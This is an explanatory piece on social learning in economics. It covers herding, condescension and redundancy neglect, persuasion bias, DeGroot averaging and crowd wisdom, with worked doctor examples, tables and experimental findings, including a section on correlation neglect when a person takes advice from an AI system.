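All these pairs were strangers. In *Learning in the Household* (2026), the same five researchers gave the urn task to 400 married couples in Chennai, who split their earnings equally. Husbands' private guesses were 46% less sensitive to their wives' draws than to their own, and 83% less sensitive when the experimenter reported the wives' draws directly. Wives' guesses were 10% less sensitive to their husbands' draws than to their own, a difference that could be due to chance.

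Men and women played equally well alone, although wives wrongly expected their husbands to do better. Among strangers, both sexes discounted a partner's draws by about half. So men treated their wives' draws like a stranger's, but women did not discount their husbands' draws in this way. After a discussion, both spouses gave more weight to the draws of whichever spouse had more say at home, although this is only a correlation.

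The couples also made joint guesses, which gave equal weight to both spouses' draws. Only half of the participants then repeated the joint guess in private. An extra draw by the wife improved the husband's private guess much less than it improved the joint one, so having to agree corrected the couple's decision without fully changing his own belief.

### How discounting can help a line

When two people tell each other what they have seen, giving too little weight to each other's information only makes their decisions worse. But if people decide in turn and see only earlier choices, it can help those who decide later, because a person who gives less weight to earlier choices keeps using her own signal, and her choice reveals it.

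Suppose every doctor in the line multiplies the evidence in each earlier choice by 0.46. If Ada and Ben both prescribe, their choices add 0.78 to Cleo's log-odds, which can't outweigh an unfavourable signal of her own, because that subtracts 0.85. She follows her signal and is right 70% of the time, compared with 78% if she sided with the majority of the three signals. But her choice now reveals her signal to the fourth doctor. A herd starts only when one choice leads by three, and such a herd is right 92.7% of the time.

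The same calculation for other discounts gives the following results.

| Discount on each earlier choice | Lead that starts a herd | Chance that the herd is right | Chance that the eleventh doctor is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, with ties settled by a coin | 2 | 75% | 75% |
| 17% | 2 | 84.5% | 84% |
| 54% | 3 | 92.7% | 89% |
| 87% | 8 | 99.9% | 75% |
| 100% | No herd | – | 70% |

Even a small discount helps, because a doctor whose signal contradicts Ada's then follows her own signal instead of tossing a coin. With a discount of 87%, the eventual herd is almost always right, but it takes about 20 doctors on average to form, so the eleventh doctor is no better off than with no discounting.

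The economists Antonio Bernardo and Ivo Welch made a similar argument in 2001. *The Hazards and Benefits of Condescension in Social Learning* (Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues, 2024) describes their model, a line in which some people are overconfident and give too little weight to earlier choices. Bernardo and Welch found, mostly by numerical calculation, that a moderate amount of overconfidence is good for society. The doctors in the last section who never look at others' choices illustrate why the amount matters. If these doctors make up half the line, 85% of choices are correct in the long run, compared with 97% if they make up a tenth. If they make up a hundredth, 99.7% are correct, but the others need a thousand or more choices to detect a wrong herd.

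### The condescension theorem

Arieli and colleagues proved a general result for unbounded signals. In their model, people read their own signals correctly but share a false belief about how good other people's signals are.

Suppose a doctor starts with even odds that a treatment works and then sees her own evidence. Let F(q) be the probability, averaged over the two states, that she now thinks the treatment has less than a probability q of working. When q is small, F(q) behaves like q^α, and the exponent α measures how rare strong signals are. For the doctors whose evidence is a score between 0 and 1, α is 1, so about one in a hundred receives evidence that leaves less than a 1% chance that the treatment works. If α were 2, about one in ten thousand would. People believe that the exponent for others is α̃, and they are condescending if α̃ is greater than α. If α̃ − α is 0.5, they think evidence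 that leaves less than a 1% chance is about ten times rarer than it is.

If the gap lies between 0 and 1, everyone from some point on chooses correctly, and the expected total number of wrong choices is finite. If it is below 0, a wrong herd may form and last forever. If it is 1 or more, no herd forms and people keep making both choices indefinitely.

A rough calculation that ignores constants shows where these limits come from. After n matching choices, the people in a herd still give some probability x to the herd being wrong. The next person breaks away only if her own evidence outweighs the record of earlier choices. If the herd is wrong, this happens with probability of about x^α. If the herd is right, the probability is only about x^(α+1), because evidence that strong would have to be misleading.

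People in the herd think that a dissenter would appear with probability x^α̃ if the herd were wrong, so each matching choice raises their log-odds by about that amount. After n choices, x has therefore fallen to about n^(−1/α̃). The probability that the next person dissents is then about

n^(−α/α̃) if the herd is wrong, and n^(−(α+1)/α̃) if it is right.

The sum of n^(−k) over all n is infinite when k is at most 1, and someone is then certain to break away from the herd eventually. When k is larger, the sum is finite and the herd may last forever. Wrong herds are therefore sure to break when α̃ is at least α, and right herds can last forever when α̃ is less than α + 1.

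When people's beliefs are correct, the gap is 0 and the expected number of errors can be infinite, as with the doctors' scores. If those doctors instead believed the exponent was 1.5, the chance of someone leaving a wrong herd after a thousand matching choices would rise from one in a thousand to about one in a hundred.

Any one of these doctors would do better by correcting her own belief, since she could then weigh the earlier choices properly. But her mistake reveals information that helps only the people after her, and when the gap is between 0 and 1, their long-run gain is greater than the loss. People with a negative gap trust the record too much. Redundancy neglect, which means overlooking that earlier choices were partly copied, has a similar effect.

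### Whether real discounting is in the helpful range

We can't tell from the experiments where people fall in the theorem's range. The exponents describe increasingly strong and rare signals, whereas nine draws from an urn provide evidence of limited strength. Conlon and colleagues' participants also knew that their partner's balls came from the same urn, so they weren't condescending in the theorem's sense. They gave less weight to their partner's evidence even though they had every reason to think it was as good as their own.

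Discounting each earlier choice by a fixed percentage has roughly the same effect as believing that strong signals are rarer by the same proportion at every strength. This leaves the exponent unchanged, so the gap is 0. Arieli and colleagues leave this case open when beliefs are false, and conjecture that learning may be efficient or inefficient depending on finer details. For the doctors' scores, the rough calculation suggests that discounting helps. The chance that a wrong herd survives n choices falls like n^(−1/w), so its expected length is infinite when w is 1 but finite for any smaller positive w, including the 0.83 implied by the online experiment.

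The cascade experiments are closer to the simpler line with 70% signals. When a doctor sees two independent choices against her own signal, the odds that her signal is wrong are 2.3 to 1, above both Weizsäcker's threshold and the lower one that Ziegelmeyer and colleagues found. If she behaves like the average player, she copies the earlier choices, and the herd is right 84.5% of the time, as with the 17% discount. This figure assumes that everyone behaves like the average player. According to Arieli and colleagues, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021) found sizable groups of both people who consistently favour private information and people who consistently favour social information. A line that mixes the two could do better or worse than 84.5%, depending on who chooses early.

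## Counting the same evidence more than once

A doctor who gives her colleagues' evidence too little weight may still count some of it several times. Suppose she starts out undecided about a new treatment, then reads in five newspapers that it works. All five took the story from one news agency, which is right about such stories 70% of the time. If she treats the reports as five separate findings, she adds 0.85 to her log-odds five times and becomes 98.6% sure. If the papers only reprinted the agency's story, she should add 0.85 once and be 70% sure.

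The correct confidence is harder to work out if the papers also did their own checking. Suppose each paper asked a different specialist, who is right 60% of the time, and printed the story only because the specialist agreed with it. The specialist's agreement adds 0.41, which gives each paper log-odds of 1.25, or 78% confidence. The five papers' log-odds add up to 6.26, or 99.8% confidence. But that total includes the agency's 0.85 five times, so the doctor has to subtract it four times, which leaves 2.87, or 95%. To make this correction, she needs to know that the agency was behind every report, which the papers may not mention.

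Counting the five reports as separate findings is an example of naive source attribution, a form of correlation neglect. Correlation neglect is the general error of treating related pieces of evidence as independent. It is called redundancy neglect when people watch one another act, and persuasion bias when they talk repeatedly and treat a claim they hear again as new evidence.

Eyster and Rabin (2010) built the standard model of redundancy neglect. The naive people in their model know that others act on private evidence, but don't think through how others learned from one another. This is a lapse of attention, not a belief that everyone else is too simple to learn. They still handle publicly known sources correctly. If the doctor had read the agency's story herself and knew that every editor had too, five reprints wouldn't change her belief, whereas someone with persuasion bias would become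 more confident with each one.

### How naive herding works

In Eyster and Rabin's model, people speak in turn, and each announces exactly how likely she thinks the claim is. Write s₁, s₂ and so on for the log-odds of each person's own signal, and B₁, B₂ and so on for the log-odds each one announces. If everyone starts from even odds, a rational person adds her signal to the last person's belief, which already contains all the earlier signals:

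Bₜ = Bₜ₋₁ + sₜ

A naive person takes every earlier belief as fresh evidence and adds them all:

Bₜ = B₁ + B₂ + … + Bₜ₋₁ + sₜ

Ada announces s₁, and Ben correctly announces s₁ + s₂. Cleo should add her signal to Ben's belief, but she adds it to Ada's and Ben's together, so she counts Ada's signal twice. The fourth person counts it four times, once through Ada, once through Ben and twice through Cleo. These are the weights that each naive speaker gives to the signals so far:

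| Speaker | 1st signal | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | | | | | | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | | | | | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | | | | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | | | 8 |
| 5 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | | 16 |
| 6 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 32 |

The weights double because each speaker announces a belief that already includes all earlier announcements, and the next speaker counts both that belief and those announcements. From the second speaker on, the first signal carries half of the total weight, the second signal half of what remains, and so on.

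Suppose every signal is right 70% of the time and the first two are wrong. Those two signals get three quarters of the weight in every later speaker's belief, so no number of right signals can outweigh them. If the next four signals are right, a rational sixth speaker is 84.5% sure of the truth, while a naive one is more than 99.99% sure of the falsehood. If only Ada's signal is wrong, it exactly cancels the right signals that follow, and everyone after her stays at even odds until a second wrong signal tips the line toward the wrong answer. The line therefore always ends up on the side of Ada's signal, so however many people join it, it is wrong 30% of the time, as often as a person who decides alone.

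When Ben's signal matches Ada's, he is 84.5% sure, and an attentive listener might notice that a single 70% signal could not make him that confident. Eyster and Rabin suggest that a naive person who hears such an announcement attributes it to the strongest possible signal. If the first two signals are wrong, the group still comes to believe the falsehood, because each later speaker then seems to have one more signal for the wrong side, but its confidence grows more slowly.

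Their main results avoid this problem by allowing signals of any strength, such as the doctors' scores between 0 and 1. With these scores, rational people always learn the truth eventually. In simulations of naive people, about 11% of lines became fully convinced of the falsehood. By the tenth speaker, 11% of naive people gave the true claim a probability of 5% or less, compared with 0.2% of rational people.

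Rational people can't make confident mistakes this often, though they can often herd on a wrong answer with less confidence. Eyster and Rabin show that if two possibilities start out equally likely, a person who applies Bayes' rule will become at least q sure of the false one with a probability of at most (1 − q)/q. This limit holds for any network, regardless of what people can see of one another. For q = 99%, the probability is at most 1 in 99.

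Naive people can even do worse by listening to others. Suppose the penalty for an announcement is the fourth power of its distance from the truth. A naive line ends up at the wrong extreme in 11% of cases, so its average penalty is about 0.11, while someone who ignored all evidence and always said 50% would have a penalty of 0.06. In another version, three people take turns indefinitely and get a new signal each time. Each could learn the truth from her own signals alone. When they listen to one another, each remembers what she has said, so the weight on early signals grows by a factor of about 1.6 per turn instead of 2, but the group can still converge on the falsehood.

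Naive people in a line keep adding up one another's beliefs, so their confidence in a claim usually passes 99% quickly. If everyone's confidence stays between, say, 90% and 99% for long enough, the claim is probably false, because only a steady run of contrary private signals can keep their confidence from rising further.

When people see only yes-or-no choices, as in the line of doctors who either prescribe or decline, naive people act as rational ones do, but they hold different beliefs and respond differently to news. A rational doctor who sees ten prescriptions knows that most of them were copied, so one extra unfavourable result from the hospital can make her use her own signal again. A naive doctor treats the ten prescriptions as ten independent signals, which puts her log-odds at 8.5, and the same result lowers them only to 7.6. Redundancy neglect therefore makes the consensus harder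 to overturn.

### Why rational people sometimes subtract

A naive person who sees only the speaker just before her makes no mistake, because that speaker's belief contains each earlier signal once. Most networks are less forgiving. Suppose Ben and Cleo have both heard Ada but not each other, and a fourth doctor, Dan, hears all three. Ben's belief is s₁ + s₂ and Cleo's is s₁ + s₃, so their sum counts Ada's signal twice. Dan should announce

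B₄ = B₂ + B₃ − B₁ + s₄

Dan subtracts Ada's belief, a step economists call anti-imitation. If Ben's and Cleo's beliefs stay the same, the surer Ada is, the less Dan should believe the claim.

Avoiding double counting can lead to conclusions that look perverse. Suppose Ada is 84.5% sure that the treatment works, and Ben and Cleo are each 60% sure. Ben and Cleo had both heard Ada's opinion, so their own patients must have done badly to lower their confidence that far. If Dan has no evidence of his own, he should think there is only a 29% chance that the treatment works, although everyone he has heard thinks it probably does. If his own patients' results alone would make him 60% sure, he should still end up only 38% sure.

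*Extensive Imitation is Irrational and Harmful* (Eyster and Rabin, 2013) shows, roughly, that rational people must anti-imitate whenever a network contains four people placed like these. Most natural arrangements do, including any in which several people act at the same time after seeing everyone who went before. The single line is one of the few exceptions. Eyster and Rabin also prove that a rational person who never anti-imitates can imitate at most one of any group of predecessors who have seen a common source.

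The same paper shows that a group can go wrong even if its members are far from fully naive. For example, it can go wrong if each person treats her last ten predecessors as two independent sources even though their beliefs all move together. Any group that consistently overcounts in this way has some chance of becoming completely sure of a falsehood.

Eyster and Rabin illustrate their argument with mercury, the leading treatment for syphilis from the sixteenth century to the early twentieth despite its lethal side effects. In their model, doctors see which medicines earlier doctors prescribed but not whether the patients recovered. A good medicine cures 20% of patients and a bad one 10%. A doctor who has one success with a medicine should give it up if her next six patients fail to recover. Later doctors adopt it because she did, so their prescriptions are little evidence of whether it works.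 In one version of the model, an average of 31 doctors adopt a bad medicine before someone rejects it. A rational newcomer who sees all these adoptions should still abandon it after six failures, but one who takes each adoption for a separate success would persist far longer. If two medicines were equally popular last year, the rational newcomer should think less of the one that was more popular the year before. The history can only illustrate the argument, because doctors never ran the controlled trials that would show whether mercury did more harm than good.

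### Why more links can make a group worse

If early opinions reach almost everyone, people hear them repeatedly through others. Dasaratha and He (2020), in *Network structure and naive sequential learning*, calculated how this repetition affects a naive group's accuracy. In their model, each person adds a fraction q of every earlier person's announced log-odds to her own log-odds, where q is the strength of the links in the network. With q = 1, everyone is as naive as in Eyster and Rabin's line. With a lower q, each new speaker multiplies the weights on the earlier signals by 1 + q instead of 2, so early signals dominate less.

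Signals in this model average +1 if the claim is true and −1 if it is false, with bell-curve noise of standard deviation σ. The group always becomes certain in the end, and the probability that it is certain of the falsehood is

Φ( −(1/σ) × √((q + 2)/q) )

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard bell-curve variable falls below x. If m people simply pooled their signals, they would be wrong with probability Φ(−√m/σ). An endless line of naive people is therefore only as accurate as (q + 2)/q people who share their evidence. The following figures use σ = 2, which makes a person who decides alone right 69% of the time.

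| Link strength q | Weight on the first signal | Independent signals the line is worth | Chance of a wrong consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 3 | 19% |
| 0.75 | 43% | 3.7 | 17% |
| 0.46 | 32% | 5.3 | 12% |
| 0.25 | 20% | 9 | 7% |

When links are weak, early speakers hardly influence one another, so later speakers hear nearly independent opinions, whereas with strong links they hear largely repetitions of the first few. The drawback of weak links is that the first people have little to learn from, and with no links at all, people never learn from one another.

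Dasaratha and He split the line of people into two groups and found that strengthening links within or between the groups makes a wrong consensus more likely, but strengthening those between the groups raises the risk more. If people keep the same total number of links, a more segregated society is therefore more accurate in the long run, because its members' beliefs converge more slowly and take in more independent evidence before they settle. This result requires people to announce their exact beliefs. If they can only say yes or no, and listen more to their own group, the two groups may disagree forever.

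### Sparse and dense networks in an experiment

Dasaratha and He (2019), in *An Experiment on Network Density and Sequential Learning*, tested the prediction on 1,040 people recruited online. In groups of 40, participants took turns guessing which of two states was true. Each had a private signal with the same noise as in the table above. They also had a 25% chance of seeing each earlier guess in sparse networks and a 75% chance in dense ones. They knew these probabilities, earned money for right answers and got no feedback until the end.

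The last eight people in each group were right 78% of the time in sparse networks and 73% in dense ones. Learning from others had improved their accuracy by 8.7 percentage points in sparse networks and 4.1 in dense ones. A difference this large would arise by chance about one time in forty. Dasaratha and He calculate that if people were rational, the last eight in a dense network would be right at least 96.8% of the time, so sparse networks could do better by at most 3.2 percentage points.

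In the last eight places, people went against their own signals almost equally often in sparse networks (138 times) and dense ones (136 times). When they did, they were right 82% of the time in sparse networks and 71% in dense ones, so the choices people copied were worse in dense networks. Between the tenth and twentieth places, dense groups were right slightly more often than sparse ones (73% versus 72%), as the naive model predicts. Averaged over all 40 places, density made no significant difference to accuracy.

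Extra links could also have hurt people by showing them too much. To test this, Dasaratha and He ran a second experiment with 624 people, in which the first 32 in each group saw only their own signals, so that later people saw independent guesses. This time more links helped, with accuracy of 72.5% in dense networks and 68.2% in sparse ones. Both figures are low, given that following one's own signal would have been right 69% of the time, and the early participants misread their own signals in nearly one case in five. The reversal still supports the explanation that people fail to allow for overlap. It doesn't measure how naive they were, and participants in the first experiment went against their own signals only 37% as often as the fully naive model predicts.

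### When adding up is all that people have to do

According to Dasaratha and He, *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2017) showed that correlation neglect is prevalent even in simple settings where the sources are mechanically correlated. The overlap in such settings comes from how the sources are put together, so people don't have to guess what anyone else was thinking to account for it.

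Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker (2018), in *An Experiment on Social Mislearning*, removed the need to calculate probabilities as well. They gave each of 168 students in London a number, the difference between heads and tails in 100 coin flips, and asked for the sum of that number and all the numbers that earlier players had received. Players saw all earlier answers but not the numbers behind them. In half the sessions they answered one at a time, so each only had to add her own number to the last answer.

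About 75% did that. Most of the others overcounted, and their errors stayed in the running total, so only 17% of answers from the fourth turn on matched the true sum. Players still earned £18.25 on average, compared with £16.99 if they had reported only their own numbers. The gain might disappear in a longer line. When Eyster and colleagues simulated a line twice as long with the same mix of players, the last player earned £8.26 on average, but would have earned £11.87 by using only her own numbers.

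In the other sessions, four people answered at the same time in each of six rounds. Each second-round answer should include the sum of all four first-round numbers, so in the third round a player must add up the four second-round answers, subtract three times the sum of the first-round answers and add her own number. Eyster and colleagues estimate that 35% of players did this in the third round, the most transparent case. From the third round on, 16% of answers followed the rational rule and 23% came from simply adding up every number the player could see.

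The errors grew quickly. In most games the true sum in the last round had an absolute value between 10 and 70, yet the answers averaged more than 600. Players earned £14.93 on average and would have earned £18.32 by ignoring everyone else. In the last three rounds they earned £8.90 instead of £16.60. One player in the last round applied the rational rule perfectly but answered −2,046 when the true sum was −2, because the rule only works if everyone before her has used it too, which was not the case.

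Few participants were as naive as the people in the model. A first-round number should have had a weight of 1 in last-round answers, and would have had a weight of 625 if everyone had added up all earlier answers. The estimated weight was about 20. Eyster and colleagues also point out that adding numbers differs from judging a restaurant by its reviews. Redundancy might be easier or harder to notice in everyday life than in the experiment.

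### Discounting others and overcounting them at once

These findings can be consistent with experiments in which people give too little weight to what others know, because someone can underweight every announcement and still give the first speakers' signals too much weight. Suppose naive people multiply each earlier announcement by 0.46, which matches the 54% discount in Conlon and colleagues' first experiment. The sixth speaker gives her own signal a weight of 1 and the fifth speaker's 0.46, but the first speaker's gets 2.09 because it also reaches her through the four people in between.

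Eyster and Rabin (2010) argue that a group's long-run accuracy depends less on how much people trust themselves relative to others, which herding research has concentrated on, than on how they weigh early signals against late ones. Dasaratha and He derive their link strength q from the same combination of errors, in which people fail to notice redundancy and believe other people's signals are noisier than they are. By their formula, discounting helps the group in the long run. An endless line of people who discount one another by 54% is as accurate as 5.3 independent signals, compared with 3 for a line of people who take every announcement at face value.

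Experiments with yes-or-no choices can't easily separate overconfidence from redundancy neglect, since naive and rational people often choose alike. The two errors are easier to separate when people announce exact beliefs. An overconfident person exaggerates her own signal, which should show in the first announcement, before there is anyone to copy. Redundancy neglect can't appear before the third announcement, and then shows up as too much weight on the first speaker. *Information redundancy neglect versus overconfidence* (Angrisani, Guarino and colleagues, 2017) compares the two explanations in a social learning experiment.

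Correlation neglect can also help a group. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) cites Levy and Razin's result that voters who overcount evidence give it more weight relative to their own preferences, so their votes reveal more of what they know.

### Stopping the chain of reasoning too early

Ellis and Spiegler (2026), in *Limited Belief Propagation and Contingent Thinking*, trace correlation neglect to a more general limit on reasoning. They represent a situation as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. When a perfect reasoner observes something, she updates her beliefs about its neighbours in the diagram, then uses those conclusions to update her beliefs about their neighbours, and so on. A limited reasoner follows only some of these paths, and she may draw conclusions only from what she has observed, not from what she has inferred.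 Ellis and Spiegler prove that a person who reasons this way treats any two things she hasn't observed as independent, given what she has observed.

Suppose a doctor has read a favourable article about the treatment and uses it to predict what each of two colleagues will think. The colleagues discuss all their cases with each other, so if one is sceptical, the other probably is too, but she overlooks this. If she plans to prescribe when both approve, she expects two independent confirmations, but their approvals may give her little more evidence than one would.

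People also go wrong when an event has two causes and they infer one without allowing for the other. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another door that hides no prize, and the contestant may switch. Most people don't, although switching doubles the chance of winning. Ellis and Spiegler's explanation is that contestants draw a conclusion from the door the host opened without allowing for how their own pick limited the host's choice. Redundancy neglect has the same structure. Ben's announcement depends on his own signal and on what Ada said, and Cleo infers his signal from it without allowing for Ada's influence.

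The theory fits experiments in which people reason better about an action once they have seen it. Committee voters, for example, take better account of what others know if they see the others' votes first. But seeing others' actions isn't always enough. The players in Eyster and colleagues' experiment had every earlier answer on the screen and still overcounted the evidence.

### Advice from a machine that has read the same file

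Amin and colleagues study a person who gets advice from an AI system that draws on some of the same evidence as she does. The overlap is the share of the system's evidence that she already has. A rational person would account for the overlap, and the advice could never leave her worse off. A person with correlation neglect treats the advice as independent of her own evidence, so she counts the shared evidence twice. The advice helps her only if the benefit of its new information outweighs the harm from double counting.

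Suppose a doctor estimates how well a treatment works from the average result of ten patients, and the machine reports the average of its own set of patients, about three quarters of whom are also among her ten. She combines the two averages, weighting each by its number of patients, so every shared patient counts twice. If individual patients' results have a variance of 1 and she has no other information, the expected squared errors are as follows.

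| Machine's patients | Of these, also hers | Doctor alone | Machine alone | Doctor using both naively |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 0.100 | 0.250 | 0.102 |
| 8 | 6 | 0.100 | 0.125 | 0.093 |
| 13 | 10 | 0.100 | 0.077 | 0.081 |

She does slightly worse with the weakest machine, and with the middle one she does better than either would alone. With the strongest, she would do best to adopt its answer unchanged. Amin and colleagues find the same sequence at intermediate levels of overlap. At low overlap, advice helps even a person who neglects correlation. At high overlap, combining the two never beats using the better one alone, so the best choice switches directly from the person to the machine as the machine improves. They expect better machines to leave the overlap roughly unchanged as long as they draw on the same pool of evidence, so better AI alone wouldn't eliminate double counting.

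The errors in the table differ little, but her confidence changes more. With the weakest machine, she believes she has 14 patients' worth of evidence and expects a squared error of 0.071, when the true figure is 0.102. The gap between confidence and accuracy can be much larger for rare diseases. Amin and colleagues describe a disease that affects one person in a thousand, with a doctor and a machine that each detect 70% of cases and raise a false alarm for 1% of healthy people. One alarm means a 6.5% chance of disease, and two independent alarms mean 83%. If the machine had read the same scan as the doctor and always made the same mistakes, its alarm would add no information and the chance would remain 6.5%, but a doctor who took it for an independent second opinion would believe the chance was 83%.

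## Repeated averaging of neighbours' opinions

The people in Eyster and Rabin's line each speak once, but colleagues in a hospital talk every week, so a doctor may hear her own opinion again in what others tell her. Economists usually model such conversations with the DeGroot rule, which the statistician Morris DeGroot proposed in 1974. In every round, each person replaces her opinion with a weighted average of her own and her neighbours' opinions.

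Suppose the doctors want to know what percentage of patients recover on the new treatment. Write p(t) for the list of their estimates after round t, and Tᵢⱼ for the weight that doctor i gives to doctor j's estimate. Each doctor's weights add up to 1. If T is the table of all these weights, then

p(t) = T p(t − 1), and therefore p(t) = Tᵗ p(0)

where p(0) lists the first estimates. The weights stay the same however long the doctors go on talking.

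### Why the rule is right only once

In the first round, averaging can follow exactly from Bayes' rule. Suppose each doctor's first estimate is the true percentage plus an error, the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, and nobody knows anything else. A doctor should then average the estimates, giving more weight to the more precise ones. If all are equally precise, she should give her own estimate and each one she has heard equal weight.

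From the second round on, the estimates are no longer independent, because the doctors have already used one another's figures. Averaging them again in the same way is a case of persuasion bias, which DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003) modelled in *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*. Suppose Ada talks to Ben and Cleo, who don't talk to each other. Ada's first estimate is 70, and Ben and Cleo each start at 40. These estimates are equally reliable, so the best answer is their average, 50. In each round, Ada averages all three figures, while Ben and Cleo each average their own figure with Ada's.

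| Round | Ada | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 70 | 40 | 40 |
| 1 | 50 | 55 | 55 |
| 2 | 53.3 | 52.5 | 52.5 |
| 3 | 52.8 | 52.9 | 52.9 |
| Eventually | 52.9 | 52.9 | 52.9 |

Ada reaches the right answer, 50, after one round but then abandons it. She treats Ben's 55 as new information, although it is only the average of her own 70 and the 40 he has already told her. If she noticed this, she would stay at 50. Ben could also reach 50, because he knows that Ada's 50 is the average of her 70, his 40 and Cleo's figure, which must therefore be 40. All three would then agree on 50 in the second round.

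### Who decides the consensus

The final opinion is a weighted average of the first opinions, and the weight on a person's first opinion is her social influence. Averaging the estimates once more can't change where they end up, so the influences must satisfy s = sT, where s lists them. In other words, a person's influence is the sum of the influences of everyone who listens to her, each multiplied by the weight that the listener gives her. For Ben, who gets a third of Ada's weight and half of his own,

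s(Ben) = s(Ada)/3 + s(Ben)/2

so his influence is two thirds of Ada's. The same is true of Cleo's. Since the three influences add up to 1, Ada's is 3/7 and the others' are 2/7 each. The consensus is (3 × 70 + 2 × 40 + 2 × 40)/7, or about 52.9.

If links run both ways and people weight everyone they hear equally, a person's influence is proportional to the number of opinions she averages, including her own. DeMarzo and colleagues conclude that influence depends on both how well connected people are and how accurate they are. Ada's influence would be 3/7 even if her evidence were the worst of the three.

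The loss of accuracy is small in a group of three. If every first estimate has the same variance, the variance of the consensus is that figure multiplied by the sum of the squared influences, here 17/49. This makes the consensus as accurate as 2.9 independent estimates instead of 3. But suppose Ada talks to everyone in a group of n doctors, and the others talk only to her. Ada averages n opinions and each of the others averages two, so her influence is

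n / (3n − 2)

which is 35% in a group of 11 and 34% in a group of 101. It never falls below a third. The consensus among 11 doctors is worth 6 independent estimates, the consensus among 101 is worth 8.5, and no group of this shape can reach 9. Yet Ada knows the average of all 101 estimates after the first round. A group can avoid some of this loss with a modified averaging rule that resists errors better.

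DeMarzo and colleagues also show that repeated averaging makes people's opinions on many issues line up along a single left-right spectrum. In the example of the three doctors, the gap between Ben and Cleo halves every round, while the gap between Ada and the average of the other two shrinks to a sixth. After five rounds, 1/32 of the first gap remains but less than 1/7,000 of the second. Whatever the doctors discuss, Ben and Cleo are therefore at opposite ends of the small disagreement that remains, with Ada in the middle.

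### When a large crowd gets it right

Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, call a growing society wise if everyone's final opinion under the DeGroot rule converges to the truth. They prove that this happens if and only if the largest influence shrinks towards zero as the society grows. Because influences add up to 1, the sum of their squares can't exceed the largest of them, so the variance of the consensus vanishes when the largest influence does. Otherwise, one person's error still affects the outcome however large the society gets.

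This result is more hopeful than earlier work. According to Golub and Jackson, DeMarzo and colleagues had shown that a group of fixed size makes the best use of its information only if its weights meet a very exact condition. A large group can come close to the truth without meeting that condition. If links run both ways and everyone weights her contacts equally, a large group fails to come close only when one person keeps a fixed share of all the links as the group grows, as Ada does.

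With unequal weights, influence is less obvious. Suppose each of Ada's colleagues gives her 1% of their attention and keeps 99% for their own opinion. If Ada also gives 1% to all of them together, she has half the total influence, however large the group. If she gives them 50%, her share falls to 2%. Her influence depends on how much attention each colleague gives her compared with how much she gives all of them together.

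A person can have a lot of influence with few direct listeners. Suppose people sit in a long line, and each gives 90% of her weight to the person before her and 10% to the person after. The first person has nobody before her, so she gives that 90% to herself. Only one other person listens to her directly, but that person also has a listener, and so on down the line, so the first person has 89% of the influence.

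Golub and Jackson show that such cases can't occur if no small group gets vastly more attention from the rest of society than it gives back, and no small group ignores almost everyone outside it. They also show that a society can't be wise if a group of fixed size gets at least a fixed share of everyone's attention, directly or through others.

### Agreement can be fast and wrong

How quickly opinions converge does not determine whether they converge to the truth. Golub and Jackson show this with four extreme societies. The figures below are for 101 people whose first estimates are equally good, with stubborn listeners putting 99% of the weight on their own opinion.

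| How people listen | Independent estimates the consensus is worth | Rounds until disagreement halves |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone weights everyone equally | 101 | 1 (it disappears) |
| Everyone adopts one person's opinion | 1 | 1 (it disappears) |
| Everyone gives 99% to herself and spreads 1% equally over the group | 101 | 69 |
| Everyone gives 99% to herself and 1% to the same person | 1 | 69 |

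How quickly people agree depends on how divided the network is. If it consists of groups that talk mostly among themselves, people within each group soon agree, but the groups take a long time to agree with one another. In some networks opinions never settle, as when two people each adopt the other's opinion completely and so swap opinions forever. Opinions do converge if a chain of attention leads from each person to every other and at least one person gives her own opinion some weight. But people who keep returning to their first opinions may disagree permanently.

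### When most people start with no opinion

Banerjee, Breza and colleagues (2021), in *Naïve Learning with Uninformed Agents*, prefer the DeGroot rule to full Bayesian reasoning because it fits most experiments better, but object that it requires everyone to have an opinion from the start. For example, most villagers have no opinion about small loans until a lender opens a branch nearby. In their version, people without an opinion stay silent until they hear one. They adopt it if they hear only one, and average them if they hear several. Opinions therefore spread outwards from the few people who have evidence, and averaging begins where different opinions meet.

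Suppose ten doctors have offices along a corridor and each talks only to those next door. Only the first and third doctors have evidence. The second doctor hears both and averages them, but everyone from the fourth to the tenth hears the third doctor's estimate first. By the time opinions settle, the third doctor has 87.5% of the influence and the first has 12.5%, so their two pieces of evidence are only as informative as 1.3 equally weighted pieces. If the two informed doctors had offices at opposite ends, each would have half the influence.

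A person's influence therefore depends mainly on how many people first hear the news from her, with well-connected listeners counting for more. This makes Golub and Jackson's condition insufficient. Banerjee and colleagues construct a network in which nobody has more than three neighbours, so it would be wise if everyone started with evidence. Most people are on a huge ring, with widely spaced shortcuts to a small branching hub in the middle. The opinion of the informed person nearest to a shortcut reaches the hub first. It then spreads through all the other shortcuts before other opinions have moved far along the ring, so almost everyone hears it first. In a large enough network of this kind, that one person's evidence almost entirely determines what the group ends up believing.

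More realistic networks do better. If people mostly know others who live nearby, and have a few distant contacts, Banerjee and colleagues prove that the expected variance of the consensus is at most a constant multiple of the lowest possible. The constant could still be large, so they simulated their rule on the networks of 75 villages in the Indian state of Karnataka. The villages averaged 216 households, and 89% of households had answered a survey that asked whom they went to for advice. In each simulation, between 2 and 30 households chosen at random received evidence. On average, 22.4% of the information was lost.

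With four informed households, the loss varied from 26.4% in a village at the worse quartile to 16.5% in one at the better quartile. With two, the loss was larger in villages where one informed household was the first to reach many more people than the other. Inequality in the number of links, which matters under the standard rule, did not predict the loss.

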